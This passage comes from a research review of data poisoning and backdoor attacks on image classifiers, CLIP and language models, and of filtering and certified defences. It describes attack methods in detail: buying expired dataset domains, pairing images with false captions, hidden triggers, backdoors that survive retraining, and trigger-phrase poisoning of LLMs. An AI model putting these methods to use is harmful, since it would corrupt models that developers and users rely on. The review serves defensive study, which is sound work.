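| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 4.51 | 0.61 | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 232,000 |

In their summary, the researchers put the share of images an attacker could buy at 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten lists, slightly higher than their figures for the individual lists. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of any of the lists for at most $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Older lists tend to be more exposed, but an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day of its release, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it.

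An attacker who buys a domain can affect only later downloads. To count these, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each list and recorded the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images on their domains. Even so, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, that had suitable captions and came from domains that would have cost $1,000 altogether. A model trained on this copy gave the target image the attacker's label in 60% of cases. This figure is rough because they trained one model and used ten target classes. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat a chosen image as unsuitable,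 and more than 90% of attempts succeeded.

Publishing a cryptographic hash for each image prevents this attack. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file gives a different code. The user's software recomputes the code after downloading and discards images that don't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers, four LAION lists and the two Conceptual Captions lists, CC-3M and CC-12M, began including hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded.

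A hash check discards many usable images because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A developer who requires a match therefore loses 62% of the available images. Looser hashes that tolerate resizing would keep more, but an attacker can design an image to fool them. No hash helps if the image was already malicious when the dataset's makers computed its hash.

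Hashes also protect only those who check them. The two face lists in the table already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. Three lists that appeared after the study's first version had no hashes. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of defences against poisoning, assumed that its copy of CC-3M, downloaded in January 2022, was clean. More of the listed domains have probably expired since Carlini and colleagues measured them in 2022.

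### Three captions among three million

The model in the LAION-400M test was a version of CLIP, which consists of one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for an image and its own caption similar, and the lists for mismatched pairs different. To classify an image $x$, a developer writes a sentence $t_i$ for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class

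$$\arg\max_i \; \langle f(x), g(t_i) \rangle,$$

where $f(x)$ and $g(t_i)$ are the two lists and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied attackers who can add images with captions of their choice to a training set. For the targeted attack, they added the target image with captions describing the wrong class. With three such pairs among the 3 million in the CC-3M dataset, 40% of the trained models gave the target the attacker's chosen label out of 1,000 possible labels. With 15 pairs among the 15 million in the YFCC dataset, 20% did.

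The attacker must pair the image with several different captions because training can fit a false pair in two ways. It can move the image's embedding towards the caption's, which is what the attacker wants, or move the caption's embedding towards the image's. When several captions accompany the same image, moving the image's embedding is simpler than moving every caption's.

The attack needs so few pairs largely because the target image itself is in the training set with a false description. Someone would probably notice this in a collection whose labels people check.

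To plant a backdoor in CLIP, Carlini and Terzis put a checkerboard patch in the corner of 300 images, 0.01% of the CC-3M dataset, and gave them captions about the target class. The patch covered about 0.5% of each image, and the attack succeeded half the time. In some cases, the backdoor worked when CLIP classified images by comparing them with sentences but failed when the researchers trained a new last layer on CLIP's image features. A developer who uses CLIP only as a feature extractor may therefore be less exposed to this attack.

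Later work on CLIP varies what the attacker changes. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) focuses on the captions and reports that success in targeted attacks levels off at 35 poisoned pairs per target. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) leaves the images unaltered and uses something already visible in them as the trigger. If the trigger were water, for example, any photograph containing water could activate the backdoor. This attack assumes full control of training, which someone who only posts images online does not have.

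### Share or number of poisoned examples

A larger training set does not seem to dilute the effect of poisoned data in language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones on proportionally more text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, every model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison was only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

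The evidence for CLIP is similar but covers a smaller range. Carlini and Terzis cut CC-3M down to various sizes between 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size, but with 75 it weakened once the training set exceeded a million pairs. To save computing time, they measured how similar the features of images with the patch were, instead of the attack success rate. *ToxicTextCLIP* kept the share of poison fixed and enlarged the training set. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs and then levelled off, which also suggests that the number matters more than the share.

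The number of poisoned images an attack needs varies between image classifiers. Some pretrained vision transformers resist far more poisoned images than it takes to backdoor a CIFAR-10 network. The CLIP result, with 1,000 poisoned images among 400 million, shows that a tiny share can still work at a much larger scale, but it does not show whether a few hundred would have been enough.

### False labels on unaltered images

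Some attackers corrupt labels or captions and leave the images unchanged. Developers often pay crowd workers or use a trained "teacher" network to label images, and either can supply false labels. Attackers can also target captioning software. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes earlier work on compromising the models that write captions for image generators' training data.

False labels alone can create a backdoor. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested an existing attack called FLIP on CIFAR-10. FLIP uses a network trained on images with a trigger to choose label changes that make training on clean images follow a similar course. The trigger never appears in the poisoned training set. A network trained with 1,500 false labels, 3% of the total, assigned 99.7% of triggered images from one class to the class the attacker chose. Its accuracy on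 clean images fell from 92.57% to 89.47%. Random label changes only lower general accuracy.

The 99.7% figure is for a faint wave pattern over the whole image. For a small patch in the corner, Dey and Islam measured 32.4% in a single run, compared with 99.9% in the original FLIP paper. The attack may therefore be less reliable than its best result suggests.

FLIP's attacker also needs to see the training images and choose exactly which labels to change. A crowd worker who receives a random batch can't do this. Collecting several labels per image makes the attack harder still. If three workers vote on each image and an attacker controls 5% of the workers, the attacker has at least two of the three votes on about 0.7% of images, or about 11 of the 1,500 that FLIP needs. Voting doesn't protect against a compromised teacher network that labels the whole collection alone. The images are all genuine,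 so a later check has to compare the labels with what the images show.

### Downloaded networks

A developer who starts from a pretrained network does not see the images used to train it. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign backdoor still worked after retraining, but only weakly and with the convolutional layers frozen. Retraining every layer cut the success rates of several later attacks to 1–3%.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that survives retraining on clean images. The attacker teaches the network both the backdoor and the task that a developer will probably want it for, then suppresses the response to the trigger before publishing the network. When the developer retrains all layers on clean images for that task, the response returns. The attack's success rate reached 97% in their experiments. Teaching the expected task alongside the backdoor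 was critical, so an attacker has to guess the task and obtain similar images. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the backdoor transfers to unrelated tasks.

The usual success rate for poisoning attacks includes images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, which can greatly exaggerate an attack's effect. A stricter measure counts only images from other classes that change to the chosen class when the trigger is added. In one test, networks looked for tumours in tissue scans from a hospital outside the training data, and the attacker wanted the answer "no tumour". One older attack scored 57.02% on the usual measure but 1.89% on the stricter one, while the new attack scored 91.94% and 71.81%. Another older attack reached 63.26% on the stricter measure, so the new attack's advantage in this test is uncertain. On aerial photographs, the new attack made the networks label 87.46%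 of images from other classes as "parking lot", compared with at most 17.93% for the older attacks.

A developer can check a downloaded file against a hash from its original publisher. This detects a swapped file, but not a network that the publisher poisoned. *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) notes that anyone can upload pretrained models to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face with little or no verification. The platform hosted more than 1,100 versions of the paper's example, ControlNet, an add-on for image generators. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences on their networks. Six either did not reliably remove the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy or failed once the developer retrained the network. The seventh worked only for CLIP.

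### Generated training images

Developers who have too few photographs can add images from a generator. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, asked whether a compromised generator would pass a backdoor on to classifiers. They trained generators on CIFAR-10 images, with a trigger in the images of one class. When a user asks for that class, the generator produces correctly labelled images that contain the trigger. They then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images.

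The table gives attack success rates in per cent. In the direct attacks, the training set contained poisoned real images and no generated ones. COMBAT is another clean-label attack.

| Trigger | Direct, 5% poison | Generator, whole class poisoned | Direct, 2.5% poison | Generator, half the class poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (wave pattern) | 96.80 | 99.61 | 91.43 | 76.30 |
| Turner and colleagues | 67.27 | 72.19 | 36.18 | 14.13 |
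| Narcissus | 98.79 | 63.29 | 97.88 | 58.61 |
| COMBAT | 97.72 | 75.03 | 93.28 | 63.51 |

The generator reproduced simple triggers best and finely detailed ones less faithfully. When only half the images in the class carried the trigger, it appeared less consistently in the generated images. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than for a classifier trained on the real images alone, so a developer would have had good reason to keep using the generator.

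The attack was weaker on larger images, with the wave pattern succeeding 66.8% of the time on ten ImageNet classes. Most people who adapt a generator start from a pretrained one such as Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion compresses images before it learns from them, which blurs fine patterns, and ordinary fine-tuning on COMBAT images gave only 2.5% success. Lu, Li and colleagues raised this to 46.5% by redesigning both the trigger and the training.

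Ordinary poison spreads much less readily through text generated by language models. According to *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025), people rarely include a trigger in the queries they use to generate training text, so the poisoned behaviour seldom appears in that text. In Lu, Li and colleagues' attack, the class name is enough to produce the trigger, and anyone generating images for a classifier has to give that name.

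### Confirmed cases, demonstrations and anecdotes

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning an image classifier in actual use. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had carried out a real attack on a web-scale dataset. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk on the same work, Carlini (2023) said there were almost no "real" attacks despite about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning. The 2025 and 2026 work on retrained networks, label flips and generators consists of laboratory experiments.

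For *Customization under Fire* (2026), researchers uploaded malicious add-ons for image generators to the sharing site Civitai to test its defences, keeping them private so that nobody else would use them. This shows what an outsider could attempt, but the test involved generators rather than classifiers and harmed no users.

The closest thing to a real attempt to poison image data is a protest by users of the art website ArtStation. After the release of Stable Diffusion, they uploaded images reading "NoAI" to taint the training data of future generators, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). The paper reports no effect on any model.

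DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports early evidence of propaganda linked to the Russian state in text used to train AI models. In better-known cases, the propaganda appears in search results that chatbots retrieve when they answer a question. This doesn't require altering a model's training, and a developer can block the offending website. Neither kind of case involves an image classifier.

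A successful attack could easily go unnoticed. Carlini and colleagues searched for split-view poisoning in two lists, looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, they checked domains with more than ten images and found one match. Its new owner was a domain trader whose server answered every image request with an advertisement, so anyone who downloaded the images afterwards received advertisements under the old captions. In LAION-400M, about 4.2 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand of them, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. Their own attack needed only 1,000 images, so a check of a few thousand domains could easily have missed one like it.

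## Finding and removing poisoned images

A developer who can't trust every source of training images may try to find and remove the poisoned ones before training. An image file doesn't record what its maker intended, so every method for doing this must assume some difference between poisoned and clean images. Researchers have assumed that poisoned images are outliers, that a network learns them unusually fast, or that they resemble examples someone has already checked. Each assumption holds for only some attacks.

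### Outliers in feature space

Suppose 250 photographs of planes carry a small mark and the false label "bird". A network can fit those labels only by responding to the mark, so its later layers should place the marked planes some distance away from the real birds. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this idea. They train a network on the whole suspect set and then go through the classes one at a time. For each image $x_i$ with a given label, they compute the features $\phi(x_i)$, subtract the class average $\bar\phi$, and find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. The image's score is

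$$s_i = \bigl((\phi(x_i) - \bar\phi) \cdot v\bigr)^2.$$

The defense deletes the images with the highest scores, removing 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images, and then trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

A class of ten images with two features each shows the steps. Eight real birds have the features $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$, four of each, and two marked planes have $(0, 5)$. The average is $(0, 1)$, and subtracting it puts the birds at $(\pm 1, -1)$ and the planes at $(0, 4)$. The variance is 0.8 along the first feature and 4 along the second, so $v$ points along the second. Each bird scores 1 and each plane scores 16. A developer who assumes two poisoned images removes three images, the two planes and one bird.

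If the planes are closer, at $(0, 2)$, the variance along the second feature drops to 0.64, so $v$ points along the first feature instead. The planes then score 0, every bird scores 1, and the filter removes three birds and no planes.

Tran and colleagues prove that the filter works if the poisoned images are far enough away. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\sigma^2$ a limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ the average features of the clean and poisoned images. It is enough that

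$$\|\mu_c - \mu_p\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the two averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. For the CIFAR-10 backdoor of Yang and colleagues, whose 20 images make up about 0.4% of a class, the required distance is about 39. The condition is stricter than necessary, since it requires a squared distance of 30 in the first example above, where 25 was enough. But it shows that small attacks are harder to find, because a few images add little to the variance of the whole class.

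In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 marked images to one class. Before filtering, the networks gave 74.2% to 99.9% of marked test images the false label. The filter removed every poisoned image in 9 of 16 tests. After retraining, the networks gave marked images the false label at most 0.8 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data did, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter did worst against the weakest backdoor, leaving 57 of 250 poisoned images in the training set. It failed when run on raw pixels because the mark is too small a part of the picture.

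The developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the published algorithm filters every class. If the developer assumes that 250 images are poisoned, the algorithm removes 375 images from each of ten classes, 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

The filter works less well when the poisoned images have correct labels and do not show the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images per class. For most pairs of classes it caught no poisoned images, and in the best case it caught about half, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine. The features of the poisoned images were mixed with those of the clean ones, as in the second example above.

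Another weakness is that the features come from a network trained on the suspect labels. For an attack that only changes labels, Dey and Islam changed only the source of the features used to test for suspicious labels. A randomly chosen false label looked more suspicious than a true one 54.6% of the time with features from the poisoned network, barely better than chance, and 96.7% of the time with features from a public network that had never used these labels.

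### Poison that a network learns first

Zhu and colleagues used their shallow branch, which learns backdoors faster than a network's main layers, as a decoy. During training, the branch absorbs the link between trigger and label, and the developer removes the branch afterwards. The defence deletes no images, so nobody has to decide which ones are poisoned.

The branch, which they call a shortcut, runs directly from the input to the last layer. During training, the prediction is a weighted average of the main network's probabilities $P_o$ and the shortcut's probabilities $P_h$. The main network's weight is

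$$w_o = \frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o) + E(P_h)}, \qquad E(P) = -\sum_k P_k \ln P_k.$$

The entropy $E$ is large when the probability is spread over many classes and close to zero when one class has nearly all of it. The less certain branch therefore gets more weight, so the main network can learn the easy, clean images that the shortcut learned first.

On its own, the same rule would also teach the main network the backdoor, so after the first pass through the data, Zhu and colleagues penalize the two branches for having similar features or making similar predictions. Further terms keep the shortcut learning in the same direction as before and push the main network away from that direction. Without these terms, five attacks on a small CIFAR-10 network still succeeded on 90.79% of triggered images on average, compared with 0.48% when all of them were used.

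On a ResNet-18, the defence cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.54% to 0.44%, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.50% to 93.44%. It made training take about 27% longer on the small network. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, the defence reduced the small network's accuracy only slightly, from 91.19% to 90.37%. Five rival methods that divide the training images into trusted and suspect ones reached only 70.10% to 85.96% on the same data.

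The loss in accuracy was larger than average in one class. Zhu and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 targeted class 0, the planes. The defended network classified 84.4% of clean planes correctly, compared with 90.8% for a network trained on clean data. The other nine classes lost about half a point on average. By the end of training, the shortcut gives almost every image the attacker's label. That label is correct for real planes, so the penalty for matching the shortcut pushes the main network away from the right answer.

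For two of the attacks, clean accuracy also drops at high poison rates (above 30% for WaNet and above 40% for Dynamic). Both attacks put triggers on additional images that keep their true labels, which make up another 20% of the training set for WaNet and 10% for Dynamic. At a poison rate of 50%, only 30% of the images have no trigger under WaNet, and 40% under Dynamic. Few outside attackers could control so much of a training set.

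More practically, the defence depends on the size of the shortcut. On the small network, WaNet succeeded on 1.33% of triggered images when the shortcut had two blocks of layers, but on 81.71% with one block and 80.41% with three. Zhu and colleagues derive the size from the network's design, and their rule worked in their tests, but a developer facing a new attack has no triggered images to check whether it still works.

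Zhu and colleagues also tried three attacks designed against the defence, including one meant to make the network learn poisoned images more slowly. None succeeded on more than 1.90% of triggered images. But they attribute this to the triggers transferring poorly from the attacker's network to a freshly trained one. An attack whose triggers transferred better might succeed more often.

### Comparing images with verified examples

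Some developers may be able to have experts examine a few images closely. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts from 22 such images from CIFAR-10, of which 20 are confirmed clean (two from each class) and two are confirmed poisoned. A classifier trained on 22 images would memorise them, so *SAGE* trains nothing on them and only measures how similar every other image is to each of the 22.

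The similarities come from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection that the attacker has not touched. In each training step, Han and colleagues split a batch in two and predict the labels of one part from the most similar images in the other. This teaches the network to give similar features to images of the same class. They then freeze it and compute a score for each suspect image $i$:

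$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}.$$

The sum runs over the verified images, $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two feature lists. The parameter $\tau$ is learned in training and controls how much the closest verified images dominate the score. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

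Suppose $\tau$ is 13, the two verified poisons are frogs, and a suspect frog has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons, 0.6 to the two clean frogs and 0.2 to the other 18 images. Its score is 0.98, so SAGE removes it. If the suspect is equally similar to the clean and poisoned frogs, its score is slightly below 0.5, and SAGE keeps it.

The example also shows why the verified set needs clean images from every class. Without clean frogs in that set, an unpoisoned frog image with a similarity of 0.6 to the poisoned frogs and 0.2 to everything else would score about 0.95. In Han and colleagues' tests, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when the verified set was chosen without regard to class balance, compared with a few hundred when the set was balanced.

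SAGE was tested against feature collision, the bullseye polytope and gradient matching, with 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. On average it found at least 480 of the poisoned images and removed 769 to 995 images in all, so 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. It reduced the success rate of the bullseye polytope from 95–100% to 0%, and that of gradient matching from 75–100% to at most 5%, or one attempt in 20.

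The gradient-matching result probably overstates the filter's effect. Clean accuracy fell by about 5 points in these tests, which is a lot for a training set that lost less than 2% of its images. Another filter, Deep k-NN, removes images whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours in feature space. It found only 19 to 56 of the 500 poisoned images, yet gradient matching then succeeded in only 5 to 10% of attempts, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with dogs, removing a quarter of 500 poisoned images made no clear difference. Some change in how the defended networks were trained may therefore also have weakened the attack.

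SAGE was less successful against clean-label backdoors. In these tests, the attacker poisoned 500 images, a tenth of one class. Han and colleagues used the same training procedure with every filter. The three "Wicked" attacks choose which images of the class to poison. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE | SAGE |
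|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 80.7 | 7.0 | 27.2 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 56.8 | 10.2 | 46.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 7.2 | 34.0 |

FLARE, which looks for abnormal responses in all layers, had the lowest rates on the three Wicked attacks. But it discarded so much data that clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%, while with SAGE it stayed between 92.8% and 94.9%. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups by their features and discards the smaller one. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures. Activation clustering and SPECTRE both worked against Narcissus but did much worse against the other three attacks, so success against one backdoor is weak evidence that a defense will work against another.

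On TinyImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts instead of 6, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

The two confirmed poisons are the hardest part to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a test by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had faint changes and correct labels. At a poison rate of 1%, an annotator who recognises 14% of them would have to check about 1,400 random images to find two, and would pass about a dozen other poisoned images as clean. Han and colleagues suggest that forensic work after an incident could supply confirmed examples, but a developer with no reason to suspect an attack would have none.

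The paper does not test what happens if the clean part of the verified set contains a poisoned image. It also does not test an attacker who deliberately makes the poisoned images unlike one another, which it describes as the most basic threat to the method. The CIFAR-100 features may also work less well on images such as medical scans.

### Poison designed with a filter in mind

Most tests of filters use attacks that were not designed to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attacks that were. They considered five common filters, which remove training examples for reasons such as being far from their class average, far from their nearest neighbours, or badly fitted by a trained model. All the existing attacks they tried failed against such filters, but attacks designed to satisfy the filters' criteria got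 through.

Their explanation is that anomaly detectors are suited to errors that arise independently, such as those from a faulty camera or a careless labeller. An attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that each looks normal beside the others. For example, a filter that searches for isolated images has no basis for flagging a poisoned image that belongs to a group.

In Koh and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the attacker added 3% poisoned images and each filter removed 5% of each class. The test error of a linear classifier rose from 7.5% to 15.2% with one filter and 13.7% with another. The attacks had less effect on two simpler image tasks, including telling 1s from 7s. The study covered only linear classifiers and indiscriminate poisoning, so it does not give a success rate for deep networks. The attacker in these image tests also knew the clean data and the training method. Even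 so, the results show that a filter's success against older attacks is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows about it.

### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, raise the more basic objection that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature of the images. To show this, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained classifier then tended to label other things with hats as cats. Some triggers also exist without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes a CIFAR-10 classifier towards "deer".

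Two training sets can have identical images and labels even though only one is poisoned. In the first, the photographers happened to photograph many cats wearing hats, while in the second, an attacker added the hats. A filter that examines only the images and labels must give the same result for both sets, so it will either delete legitimate images from the first or keep poisoned images in the second.

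This reasoning is sound, but its importance depends on the trigger. A photo of a cat in a hat could be legitimate, whereas hundreds of images of unrelated objects with the same white square in the same corner, all labelled "frog", almost certainly did not arise by chance. This still assumes that such coincidences are rare, but few developers would dispute that. Evidence from outside the images can also distinguish poisoned images from legitimate ones, for instance if all the cats in hats came from one recently sold domain.

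A developer may also not care who put the feature there, because if the classifier labels any picture with a hat as a cat, strangers can exploit the fault either way. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most known types of backdoor have natural counterparts in networks trained on clean data, including small patches that change the label. But if the feature is a tennis ball, deleting every picture of one would be a poor way to repair the fault, since the classifier is supposed to recognise tennis balls.

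Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a defence should state its assumption. Theirs is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be how well networks do, on average, on an image with a certain feature when $k$ other training images have that feature. The strength of the feature is $g(k+1) - g(k)$, the gain from one more such image. They trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half of it, to estimate how much each training image helps networks predict the label of every other. Then they searched for groups of images that strongly help networks predict one another's labels, and removed the most suspicious 10% of the training set.

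The table shows the retrained networks' percentage accuracy on triggered test images. Accuracy on clean images was about 87% without a filter, so a figure near that means the trigger has lost its effect. "Self-paced learning" refers to a 2021 method based on the assumption that poisoned images do not help a network classify clean ones.

| Poisoned images | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
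|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| False labels, 5% | 10.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Correct labels, altered images, 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels, trigger only, 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Spectral signatures failed in both tests with false labels, although Tran and colleagues had reported near-perfect results against this kind of attack. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the filter, so the failure may be partly due to their implementation. Self-paced learning did about as well as the new method in three of the four tests and much worse in the fourth. It assumes that poisoned images don't help a network recognise clean ones, but poisoned images with correct labels can.

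The strongest-feature method kept accuracy on triggered images above 83% in all eight of Khaddaj and colleagues' settings, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. It also required training 100,000 networks, which most developers cannot do. The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature can also fail. In one test with 5% false labels, half of the training set already contained so much poison that another poisoned image added nothing, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The method worked only after the researchers trained the networks on 30% of the data instead of half.

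Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if the trigger is not the strongest feature, some other feature would make a better trigger, and there is no reason for a defence to remove the weaker one first. But a developer would want protection from both, and an attacker only needs a trigger that works. A clean training set also has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare breed of dog as an example of a strong feature, because one more picture of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed.

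### The loss of rare but honest images

A filter that searches for unusual images will tend to remove unusual clean ones. In the example with two features, suppose the two images at $(0, 5)$ are real birds of a rare species instead of marked planes. Their scores are still 16, so the filter still removes both, leaving only birds of the common kind.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), objected in the published reviews that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether harmless outliers would mislead the filter. Tran and colleagues had run a related test, in which they merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to make it more varied. The filter left at most 6 poisoned images in any of 16 tests. But cats and dogs are both large groups, so the test doesn't show what happens to a small group.

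Such a filter makes the training data less representative, whether or not any of it was poisoned. Like a poisoner, it favours some observations over others, since an image's chance of being kept depends on how typical it is. Dey and Islam found that SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class to stop an attack on 3% of the labels. In Han and colleagues' tests with gradient matching, a filter called EPIC removed about 40% of CIFAR-10 but caught fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned images. Evenly spread losses would mainly make the training set smaller, but losses do more damage when they fall on a few small groups.

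Average accuracy may not reveal harm to a small group of images. If a group makes up 2% of the test images and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy drops by 1 point. A developer who filters images before splitting them into training and test sets may not see even that drop, because the filter also removed that group from the test set.

Filtering can also help an attacker, since poison does the most harm where few clean images counteract it. If a filter deletes most of the clean images of a rare type and misses some of the poison, the remaining poison has more influence on the classifier. A developer can reduce the risk by having people look at the flagged images before deleting them. Inspectors should save most clean images of rare birds and spot visible triggers, but they will often mistake faintly altered poison for clean images and return it to the training set.

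Zhu and colleagues tested their decoy on nine rare classes of German traffic signs. Average accuracy on these classes was 88.5% with the decoy, compared with 89.0% for a network trained on clean data. Changes for individual classes ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 10.

### Checking and repairing a trained network

A developer who receives a finished network has no training images to filter. One approach is to search the network for a trigger instead. Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest pattern that turns images of other classes into a given class, and flags the class as suspicious if that pattern is unusually small. This approach relies on the assumption that the trigger is small, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that a hat used as a trigger breaks it. Natural triggers in clean networks can also cause false alarms.

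Another approach is to repair the network without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Fine-pruning removes neurons that hardly respond to clean images, then trains the network a little further. Neural attention distillation retrains a copy of the network on clean images, then uses the copy to guide the original. Both need images known to be clean, and Zhu and colleagues supplied a set equal to 5% of the data. Against the same ten attacks on a ResNet-18, fine-pruning left an average attack success rate of 20.63% with a clean accuracy of 91.66%, and distillation left 10.31% with 88.64%. The decoy shortcut did better on both measures, with 0.44% and 93.44%, but it has to be in place during training.

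The repairs were least reliable against the recent clean-label attacks. Narcissus still succeeded on 50.43% of triggered images after fine-pruning and 32.84% after distillation, although both methods reduced the success rate of BadNets to below 2%.

Inspection has a theoretical limit if the person who trained the network is malicious. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that such a trainer can plant a backdoor in a network that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Only someone with a secret key can use the backdoor. Even proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure does not rule out a backdoor, because the trainer can manipulate the procedure's random numbers. An attacker who only supplies images does not control those numbers, so the result leaves open whether inspection can find every backdoor created by poisoned data.

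## Training methods that limit what a few images can change

Certified defences restrict how training uses each image, which makes it possible to prove a limit on the effect of any small set of images, whatever those images show. Unlike filters, they don't try to find the poisoned images.

### A vote among separate classifiers

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, based such a proof on a majority vote. Their method has three steps:

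1. A fixed rule assigns every training image to one of $k$ groups. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide the sum by $k$ and use the remainder as the group number.
2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. At test time, every classifier labels the new image, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

The rule that assigns each image to a group must depend on that image alone. If the developer assigned images to the groups in rotation, adding one image at the start would move all the later ones to other groups, and this single change could affect every classifier. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the images within each group and fix the random numbers.

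An added image joins exactly one group, and a removed image leaves exactly one. Either change affects one classifier and therefore one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the label cannot change as long as the number of additions and removals is at most

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

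where $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 140 of 250 classifiers vote "cat", 60 vote "dog" and the remaining 50 vote for various other classes. Any 39 additions or removals of training images leave the answer unchanged, because even if each one switches a vote from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still leads 101 to 99. A fortieth could produce a tie at 100, and the result would then depend on which class has the lower class number.

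Replacing an image counts as two changes, because the new pixels can put it in a different group. One group then loses an image and another gains one. In the example, the guarantee covers 19 replaced images.

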